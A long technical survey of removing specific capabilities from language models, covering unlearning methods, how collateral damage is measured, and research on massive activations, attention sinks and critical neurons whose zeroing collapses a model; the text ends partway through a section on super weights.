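# Shared general-purpose components and the removal of specific capabilities from language models

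## What it means to remove one capability from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training on that one task gives it many capabilities, from translation and programming to answering questions about virology. A developer may want to remove one of them and keep the others. Hazardous biology is the usual example. But the capabilities may not sit in separate parts of the network. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, zeroed 90 of the roughly 1.2 million small components in an 8-billion-parameter model, and its scores fell to zero on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems. If every task depends on the same few components, it may not be possible to remove one capability alone.

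### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

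$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the vector, $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention, and $m$ is the contribution of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so whatever one layer writes there can reach all the later ones.

Tokens exchange information only through attention. Each attention head computes a weight for every earlier token and copies a weighted blend of their contents into the current token's stream. The MLP then works on that token alone. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a head that brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same stream, where an MLP combines them into a representation of the actual bridge.

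Inside the MLP, one matrix expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, a nonlinear function pushes many of them to zero or near it, and a second matrix maps the list back to the size of the stream. The numbers in the longer list are the MLP's neurons. Attention heads also have matrices, for their queries, keys, values and outputs, and all of these matrices are called projection matrices. Normalization divides the stream by its overall size before an attention or MLP step, so one enormous coordinate shrinks all the others. Some models have a few such values, known as massive activations. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

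Papers in this literature define "neuron" differently. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that it can mean a single dimension of any activation, but considers only those in the middle of the MLP. Ji and colleagues count each row or column of every projection matrix as a neuron, including those in attention. "Unit" is a safer term for any single part that someone can switch off, such as a neuron, a coordinate of the residual stream, a head, an expert, or even one weight. A unit is critical if zeroing it, alone or with very few others, makes the model fail on all tasks. "Shared infrastructure" is a broader term for units or directions that the model uses on nearly every input, whatever the task.

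Switching a unit off usually means zero ablation, which replaces its output with zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs. The two are nearly equivalent for a unit whose output stays close to zero. For a unit that outputs roughly 50 on every token, they are very different, because mean ablation removes only the small variation around 50, while zero ablation also removes a constant that was present throughout training.

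### Four aims that share a name

"Unlearning" originally meant deleting the influence of particular training data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines this formally. The training data $D$ consists of the forget set $F$, which is the part to delete, and the retain set $R$, which is everything else. Training involves chance, so each procedure yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if it yields the same distribution as training from scratch on $R$, and approximate if the two distributions are within some stated distance of each other.

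The standard of comparison is therefore a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) keeps the usual label "gold standard" in quotation marks because retraining does not guarantee that the unwanted information is gone from the model's parameters or outputs. A model that never saw a certain phone number can still generate it from the patterns in other phone numbers. Retraining is also often too expensive for models as large as today's.

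The retraining standard can also require a model to lose useful skills. Suppose a developer trains its model, without permission, on mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics in general. Yoon and colleagues argue that deleting the influence of those solutions must also delete the improvement, to the extent that a model trained without them would lack it. By this definition, a method that makes the model forget the solutions but keeps the skill has failed. This makes the retrained model an odd target for a developer who wants to remove one dangerous capability and keep every useful skill that came with it.

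Suppression is a weaker goal than removal. The developer only wants the model to stop producing certain outputs, and may train it to refuse or add a filter. The knowledge often stays in the weights. Yoon and colleagues cite work that recovered it by paraphrasing questions, by training the model a little further, and even by quantizing the model, which just stores the weights at lower precision.

Editing changes a single association, for example so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Everything else should stay the same.

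Removing a capability is harder than any edit of this kind. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes knowledge as typically localized, whereas capabilities combine many pieces of knowledge and so are spread more widely through the parameters. A model might also rebuild the lost capability from harmless pieces it kept. No list of documents defines the target, so someone has to decide what to remove and what to keep. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could not help anyone synthesize anthrax but could still help with culturing yeast.

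In common usage, unlearning is any change to a trained model that makes it lose chosen knowledge or a chosen capability. Yoon and colleagues would like to reserve the term for the deletion of data, and they have a point, since papers often claim one aim and measure another. Under the broader definition, the forget set is text that represents what should go, whether or not the model ever trained on it, and the retain set is text that represents what should stay. Collateral damage is the loss of performance on retained material that the removal causes.

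### The main methods

Pruning is the bluntest of them: find the units that serve the unwanted capability and delete them. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, run the model on both sets of text, record how active each neuron $n$ is, and compute

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(\text{forget}, n)}{I(\text{retain}, n) + \epsilon}$$

where the importance $I$ is usually the average absolute activation and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They zero the neurons with the highest scores, recompute the scores on the damaged model, and repeat, because a backup part of the network sometimes takes over the job. Zeroing is a reasonable choice here, as most of these neurons sit at zero most of the time anyway. A neuron that is equally busy on everything scores close to 1, so the ratio steers pruning away from shared infrastructure, at least until the specialized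 neurons run out.

Gradient ascent works on the weights instead. Ordinary training lowers the loss $\ell$, the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. Ascent on the forget set raises it. On its own this tends to wreck the whole model, so the standard recipe adds ordinary descent on the retain set. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, give the objective to minimize as

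$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell]$$

with $\lambda$ setting how much retention counts. The first term has no lower limit. A model can always get worse at the forget set, which means somebody has to choose when to stop, and the second term does not reliably prevent a collapse.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, scrambles the model's internal vectors. The developer picks a layer in the model and trains on two terms,

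$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

The first pushes the vector $h$ for forget text $x_f$ towards a fixed target, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes as a random unit vector $u$ times a constant $c$. The second keeps the vector for retain text $x_r$ close to its value $h_0$ in the original model. Li and colleagues introduced the approach as Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, with a less random target. They took the model's activations on a prompt that describes it as a novice in a field such as bioterrorism, and subtracted its activations on a prompt that describes it as an expert. They updated only the chosen layer and the two before it. It is unclear how much of the capability this removes. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a good part of RMU's effect comes from noise that the altered model injects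 into its own residual stream when it detects hazardous text.

Rank-one editing is much more surgical. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a lookup table, where a key vector for a subject goes in and a value vector with its properties comes out. To move the Space Needle, they average the MLP's activations at the last token of its name to get a key $k_*$, then search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

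$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ is an estimate, from Wikipedia text, of how keys vary together. Multiply $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ and the result is exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$ the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k$, so subjects whose keys overlap little with the Space Needle's hardly change. This suits a single fact. A capability has no single key to look up.

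### Measuring collateral damage

The simplest measure is retain loss, the average prediction loss on the retain set. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means about as much uncertainty as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Benchmark accuracy is closer to what users care about. Most papers use MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

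All of these are averages, which can hide large losses in individual subjects. When Li and colleagues removed hazardous biology and computer security from a 7-billion-parameter model, its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model also lost introductory virology and basic computer security. Their retain set was general Wikipedia text. They had also collected subject-specific text but didn't use it, because the method worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set.

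Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They compared an unlearned model with a retrained one example by example, and the damage was worst on examples that resembled the forgotten ones. In their analysis of linear regression, the extra error that gradient ascent leaves on a retained example grows with the square of that example's overlap with the deleted one. They count only harm that retraining would have avoided, which seems fair, since giving up the data may make some loss unavoidable. For language models, *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points to several new benchmarks built around such overlaps, and standard methods still perform poorly on them.

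There is a more basic trap in comparing methods. Any method looks gentle if it does very little. Take two invented ones, A and B, and track how far the retain loss has risen by the time the forget loss has risen by a given amount:

| Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss, method A | Rise in retain loss, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

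If A's inventors stop at 0.2 and B's inventors stop at 0.8, they will publish retain-set loss increases of 0.03 and 0.05, and A will look safer. But when both methods stop at 0.4, A increases the loss four times as much as B. A model that started with a perplexity of 12 on the retain set would then end at about 13.0 under A and 12.2 under B.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, hold forgetting equal by making all their comparisons at a forget-loss rise of 0.4. They also stop unlearning soon after the forget loss passes that of a model trained without the target data, because they consider anything further to be mere damage. A retrained model is therefore useful as a guide to when to stop, even when the goal isn't to copy it exactly. Wang and colleagues hold retention equal instead. They blend the weights from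 before and after unlearning until performance on retained data returns to normal, then measure how much forgetting remains. Either approach works, as long as forgetting or retention is held fixed.

### Three views of the obstacle

The best possible curve depends on entanglement, the degree to which the material to forget and the material to keep share structure inside the model. One view is that every capability relies on a few critical units, so a removal that disturbs them breaks everything. Another is that the shared structure is spread across whole representations. This would fit *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), which reports that ablating single elements is too coarse because one element can help to encode several things. The most hopeful view is that enough units specialize for a developer to separate capabilities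 after training, with modest damage to the rest. Pochinkov and Schoots's pruning work supports this view.

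## Outlier features, massive activations and attention sinks

Researchers agree that a few activations in a language model are far larger than the rest, and that tokens with almost no meaning receive a lot of attention. The three phenomena involved are easy to confuse. An outlier feature is a coordinate of the token vectors that is large on many tokens. A massive activation is a single enormous value at one token. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning.

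### Outlier features

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) studied outlier features in order to run large models at 8-bit precision. The simplest way to do this is to scale a block of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then round them all to whole numbers. If the largest is 60 and a typical one is 0.2, the typical one becomes 0.42 and rounds to zero. One huge value can therefore make many small ones round to zero, which is why standard 8-bit methods began to fail at around 6.7 billion parameters.

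They define an outlier feature as a coordinate that reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. They chose these thresholds for practical reasons. They picked 6.0 because using higher precision for every coordinate that reached it was enough to remove nearly all the damage from rounding. They set the other two so that exactly one coordinate would qualify in their smallest model, with 125 million parameters.

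In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a single sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values across all layers, all in the same 6 coordinates. The spread of outliers through the model looks sudden when plotted against model size. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected token positions from 35% to 75%. The growth is smooth when plotted against perplexity, which suggests that it depends more on how well a model predicts text than on its size.

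Dettmers and colleagues then zeroed these coordinates, at most seven in each model. Perplexity rose by 600–1000%, which would take a model from 13.3 to between 93 and 146. Zeroing seven random coordinates raised it by only 0.1%. Outlier features therefore look much like critical units, although this experiment measured only general text prediction, not separate tasks.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if its magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state, meaning all the token vectors at one layer. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the four largest values were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2. The fifth largest, 157, was too small to qualify. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values per layer in this model, and at most four of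 them are massive.

Massive activations also occur in predictable places. In LLaMA2-7B they occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occur only at the first token, in coordinates 2100 and 4743. Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, also has them at words such as "and" and "of". Their values barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting them to zero ruins LLaMA2-7B's performance, but fixing them at their averages changes almost nothing.

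Massive activations are distinct from outlier features. Sun and colleagues applied the 2022 definition of outlier features to the two LLaMA2 models and found 10 in the smaller and 25 in the larger, none of which was a coordinate with massive activations. This is partly because an outlier feature had to be large on about 246 of the 4,096 tokens in each sequence, while a massive activation in LLaMA2-7B appears on one or two.

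The two also seem to have different origins. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) traced massive activations to MLPs in the early layers. It traced coordinates that are large across many tokens mainly to normalization, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor that is sometimes large.

### Why attention needs a sink

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to read text of unlimited length while saving memory by keeping only some of the tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens, which is the obvious approach, its perplexity on a long book was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 lowered the perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning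 hardly mattered.

Their explanation starts from the formula for attention. A head compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of each visible token $j$ and gives that token the weight

$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. This function is the softmax, and its weights always add up to one. Imagine a head that links pronouns to names. On a token that isn't a pronoun it has nothing useful to fetch, but the weights still have to go somewhere. If 1,000 visible tokens all score zero, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of 1,000 unrelated vectors to the residual stream. Now let the first token score 10 instead. It takes $e^{10}/(e^{10}+999)$, or about 96% of the weight. If its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

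The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens, but they aren't exactly zero. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues separated the sink tokens' contribution to the attention output from the rest and found it nearly identical at every position, so the head adds a small constant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites similar measurements for individual heads.

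There is good evidence that the softmax is responsible for attention sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced it with a function whose weights need not add up to one, and found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink on one simple task, which another kind of attention can solve without one.

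Sinks are also common. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had one on ordinary text, and 91% had one on random tokens. The subject of the text made almost no difference. Even a model with 14 million parameters had sinks. This makes sinks a clear example of a shared general-purpose component, but what a head copies from a sink carries very little information about any particular task.

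### From a massive activation to a sink

A head can only use a sink if the sink's key is easy to find. In most current models, massive activations take care of this through normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe the process in detail. Leaving out the learned factors, the normalization before each attention step turns a token's vector $h$ into

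$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096. At its first token, two of them are around 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the whole vector a length of about 2,970. After normalization these two become roughly 55 and −32, and a coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004. Hardly any trace of the original word is left in what the attention heads read.

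The key is this normalized vector multiplied by a matrix, so it is also nearly the same for every prompt. Training can then shape a head's queries to point towards it. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the high attention score comes from the small angle between the query and the first token's keys, even though those keys are unusually short.

The timing is consistent with a link between massive activations and attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and attention concentrates on the same tokens from layer 3 onwards. Gu and colleagues also checked the link by feeding models a single token repeated many times. In the LLaMA and Mistral models they tested, every copy develops massive activations, so none stands out, and the measured sink rate drops to zero.

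### Where massive activations come from

Massive activations usually arise in a single layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) calls it the Massive Emergence Layer and finds one in models of several families and sizes. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as large as any other. The normalization before the layer's MLP enlarges it more than the others, because its values lie on coordinates with large learned scaling factors. The MLP then enlarges it much further. Altogether the values grow by a factor of several hundred. Attention sinks appear in the next layer.

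From then on, the residual stream carries the values forward. Later layers usually add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates. Near the end of the network, one or a few layers cancel the original values by writing similar ones with the opposite sign. In LLaMA3.1-8B, for example, Raman and colleagues recorded −300.5 in coordinate 788 early on and +299.75 in the same coordinate at the last layer.

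An MLP can produce such large numbers because of its gate. Most recent models compute

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and squashes large negative ones towards zero. If the input $h$ doubles, both lists roughly double where the gate is open, and their product quadruples. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that, for the affected coordinates in LLaMA2-7B, this squaring applies almost entirely along a single direction. A token whose vector lines up with that direction sets off all of those coordinates together.

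Their derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its input roughly unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this in six models in October 2026, and it was approximately true only in LLaMA-2-7B. They offer a simpler trigger, which is one coordinate of the MLP's input that they call the gating channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token and about 1 or less at the other four, and the output reached magnitudes of around 400. As the channel's value $x$ grows, the MLP's output approaches

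$$y \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j$$

where $\omega_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled to length one, and $\alpha_j$ is a fixed number that depends only on the weights. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$. That column has a few very large entries, so the output has them as well.

To test this, Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random vectors after moving the largest entry to a chosen coordinate. Massive activations appeared when that coordinate was 894, but not when it was 0 or 1742. All six models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, have a gating channel. In three of them, the channel's value has to be strongly negative instead of positive, and five of the six rely on two or three columns rather than one. The study covers only models with ordinary gated MLPs, and it doesn't explain why a particular channel becomes the gating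 channel during training.

The accounts of Shi and Mao fit together quite well. Normalization can produce a moderately large value in the right coordinate, and the MLP then squares it. This probably happens at the first token because that token can attend only to itself, so each attention step applies the same fixed matrix to it in every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried nearly every item in the vocabularies of seven models in first position, and more than 98% of them developed massive activations there. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did. Something similar happens at periods and line breaks because they attend mostly to themselves in many early heads.

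### Removing the massive activation

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether massive activations cause sinks. Removing only what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B prevented the massive activation from forming. The sink rate, the share of heads with a sink, fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to 0. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing one stage has only a partial effect.

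The same ablation removed another odd pattern, the compression valley. Stack the vectors of all tokens into a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_j$ measure how far the matrix extends along each of its main directions. An entropy computed from them is close to zero when one direction dominates. In the middle layers of LLaMA3 8B it drops to 0.02 bits, but after the ablation it stayed at 0.4–0.5. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

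$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $M$ is the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ is the total squared length of all the others, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the others line up with the first. Suppose that the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 others. Then one direction accounts for at least 99.9% of the total even if $\alpha$ is zero. This is worth remembering when judging the view that sharing is spread across whole representations. A low entropy might look like evidence that a model packs everything into a few shared directions, yet a single token can produce it while all the other tokens stay as varied as before.

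Mao and colleagues intervened more narrowly, overwriting only the gating channel, and only at the first token, as LLaMA-3.2-1B processed ten sentences. The first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46. Part of the remaining share is automatic, since the first token always gives itself a weight of one. Even with perfectly uniform attention, a ten-token sentence would score 0.29. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5 and fell sharply only when they pushed the channel to about −7.5. Setting the channel to zero would therefore have left the sink in place, so it doesn't quite work as a simple on-off switch, despite its name.

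### Sinks without massive activations

Models can also develop attention sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. In their standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and 46.0% of heads had sinks. Adding a normalization step after each block cut the largest activation to 520 but left 44.7% of heads with sinks. Replacing normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the share of heads with sinks to 61.0%. Perplexity stayed at about 10 throughout.

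This is consistent with the ablation in LLaMA3 8B, where the heads had already learned to attend to one particular key and the ablation removed it. The softmax creates the need for a sink. Models usually meet that need with massive activations, but a model that never has them can learn another way to mark its first token.

Other experiments have also reduced large activations without removing attention sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes one in which weakening the training signal to the value vectors suppressed massive activations while sinks persisted. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a change to how layers combine cut the largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, while the sink's share of attention rose from 0.183 to 0.202. These were tiny pilot models, and even 97.9 is too small to count as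 massive. The paper also cites a larger experiment in which a gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 0.297 of the attention.

The connection between massive activations and attention sinks also varies with architecture. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and at the same time in Llama. Clamping the three largest coordinates interfered with the sink very precisely in Llama-3-8B. GPT-2 and Pythia use an older form of normalization, and their sinks seem to depend on something else. This part of the work used only eight sequences. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that replace some attention layers with linear attention, which takes less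 compute. It finds that the sink token in these models is less reliably the token with the largest activations.

### How much models differ

Much of the early evidence came from the LLaMA2 family. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on 18 models and got very mixed results. They zeroed the massive activations at the point where they first appear and measured perplexity on several sets of text. These are some of the results for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

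| Model | Original perplexity | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Seventeen of the 18 models had massive activations. Zeroing them raised perplexity above 6,000 in six models and to between 100 and 200 in three. In the other eight, perplexity rose by at most about 11%. Massive activations are therefore critical in some models and nearly irrelevant in others, even within one family, as the two Gemma-3 models show, so it is risky to generalize from a collapse in a single model.

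Owen and colleagues could not find a reliable way to distinguish the models that zeroing damages from those it doesn't. Most models without gated MLPs were unharmed, but so was Phi-4, which has them. Zeroing tended to do more damage in models like LLaMA-2-7B, where massive activations rise sharply in the first few layers, stay flat and then drop sharply at the end. Gemma-7B is an exception, because it has a different profile but was also severely damaged.

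Some of the other regularities have exceptions too. In several Gemma models, massive activations keep growing from layer to layer instead of staying constant. In Falcon-7B and two of the Gemma-3 models, they also occur at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models have them only if the input begins with the special start-of-text token, so a test that omits this token would miss them. OLMo-2-7B has none, yet its perplexity is in the same range as that of its predecessor OLMo-7B, which has them and whose performance collapses when they are set to zero.

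## The view that a few critical units carry every capability

The evidence for this view comes from experiments in which almost nothing works after a tiny part of a model is switched off. Several groups have run them, each choosing the units differently, and every group has found models that switching off a handful of units severely impairs. The largest of these models had 405 billion parameters.

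### Keystone neurons

Ji and colleagues looked for units that are busy on every task, which they call keystone neurons. They start with four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems. One set consists of a question about file sharing, the distance between two points, a request for a Python function that identifies non-prime numbers, and a word problem in Chinese about chocolates. The model writes a full answer to each. For every neuron $i$ and prompt $p$, they then compute the average activity

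$$\bar{a}_i(p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |a_i(p,t)|$$

where $a_i(p,t)$ is the neuron's output at the $t$-th generated token and $T$ is the number of tokens. Since these neurons are rows and columns of projection matrices, "channel" is a clearer word for them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 of these channels, with 4,096 weights in each.

Next they rank the channels within each matrix by activity and keep only those in the top fraction on all four prompts. They zero these channels in growing fractions, starting with the most active, and rerun the benchmarks.

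In Llama-3.1-8B, 30 channels were enough to bring accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. The same happened in all 19 models they tested, which had between 0.5 and 30 billion parameters (47 billion counting every expert in Mixtral). The sets ranged from 22 channels to 11,483, and never exceeded 0.24% of the total. Perplexity on ordinary web text was much less uniform:

| Model | Channels zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
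|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,077 | 12.42 | 18,824 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 151 | 40.32 | 9,445 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 9.70 | 1,939 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57 | 31.94 | 36.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 | 15.74 | 19.53 |

Guessing on MMLU scores 25%, so a score of zero means that the model no longer gives usable answers, which is a different failure from not knowing them. The strangest case is Qwen3-8B, which still predicts other people's text nearly as well as before but scores zero on every test. It probably fails because it has to write its own answers, and each bad token becomes part of the input for the next.

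The zero scores are also partly built into the method, which widens the set of channels until the model fails. Any network will stop working if enough of it is set to zero. The important result is how few channels it takes, so the controls matter a great deal.

Ji and colleagues ran several control tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the keystone set has 90 channels. Zeroing 90 random channels left its MMLU score at 70.6%, against 71.3% originally. Drawing all 90 from one type of matrix, such as the attention keys, gave scores between 70.2% and 71.8%. Random zeroing reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to zero only at about 144,000 channels, 1,600 times the size of the keystone set. Zeroing channels with unusually large weights did more harm, especially in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where scores fell sharply but not to zero, from 75.7% to 45.2% on MMLU and from 74.8% to 10.8% in mathematics.

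Zeroing random channels wasn't always harmless. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 of them cut the mathematics score from 94.2% to 63.8%, while the other scores barely moved. The experiments also lack an important control, which would zero channels that are as active as the keystone ones but only on a single task. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether the keystone channels matter because every task uses them or because their outputs are large.

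The choice of prompts makes little difference. Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five non-overlapping groups of prompts and measured the overlap between the resulting sets as the number of channels in both divided by the number in either. The average ranged from 73.8% in Mixtral-8x7B to 97.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, all five groups come from the same four benchmarks, and the multilingual prompts are all arithmetic problems in Chinese, so two of the four capabilities tested are really mathematics.

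Most of the keystone channels seem to form during pretraining, because base models and their instruction-tuned versions largely share them. Gemma-3-1B is an exception. The number of keystone channels is less stable. Llama-3.1-8B has 30 before instruction tuning and 90 after, and Mixtral-8x7B goes from 151 to 6,400.

### Critical neurons found by perturbation

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for units that react strongly to a disturbance. They add random noise to the token vectors at the model's input, $K = 100$ times over, and score each neuron $s$ by how much its activation changes on average:

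$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|A_s - \tilde{A}_{i,s}\right|$$

Here $A_s$ is the normal activation and $\tilde{A}_{i,s}$ is the activation in the $i$-th noisy run. They then zero the neurons cumulatively, one by one in order of this score, and stop once perplexity has risen at least tenfold. The whole search uses one 30-token Wikipedia passage.

Across 21 models, zeroing between 3 and 45 neurons was enough to raise perplexity sharply. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing three neurons raised it from 10.23 to about 22,400. The headline increase of 20 orders of magnitude comes from Gemma-7B, where zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from 9.98 to $6.25 \times 10^{21}$. A model that guessed evenly among all its tokens would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, a few hundred thousand at most, so a perplexity far above that means the model is confidently predicting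 the wrong tokens.

Accuracy fell to zero on seven benchmarks in the 72B model and in two 70B models. Some of these tests are lenient. For programming, Qin and colleagues counted any answer that contained recognizable code as correct, whether or not the code worked, so a zero means the model had stopped writing recognizable code. When asked for the capital of France, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produced a row of slashes.

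The critical neurons are a stable property of the model. In one 70B model, sixteen texts in five languages all led to the same three neurons. Disabling the seven found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also ruins older models in its family, and in the original Llama-3-70B it raised perplexity from 4.35 to 33 million. Most critical neurons are in the down-projection (the second matrix of the MLP) in the first and last few layers.

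Qin and colleagues stress that the collapse is sudden. Perplexity stays near normal as they zero the first few neurons, then jumps once they have zeroed the whole set. They conclude that the neurons work as a group and that zeroing any one alone does little. Their curves are weak evidence for this because each point adds a neuron to those already zeroed. The curves would look the same if zeroing the last neuron alone caused all the damage.

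The severity of the collapse also varies by model. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, zeroing 45 neurons raised perplexity from 7.40 to 101, and even zeroing 1,000 did not produce a hundredfold rise. That model appears much more robust than Gemma-7B, at least against this method.

Qin and colleagues' three neurons can't be compared directly with Ji and colleagues' 30 channels, because the two groups count different things. Qin and colleagues' published rates imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B, a model of the same size as the one with 1.2 million channels. Qin and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation, and zeroing the top 1,000 in each of three 70B models did only modest damage. Ji and colleagues rank by activation too, but within each matrix and across four tasks, which may be why their ranking works better. Nobody has yet run the two methods on the same model with the same definition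 of a neuron.

### Super weights

In 2024, Yu and colleagues showed that one weight can be enough. They called such parameters super weights, and found them by watching for spikes during a single run of the model. The down-projection $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output

$$y_r = \sum_c W_{rc}\,x_c$$

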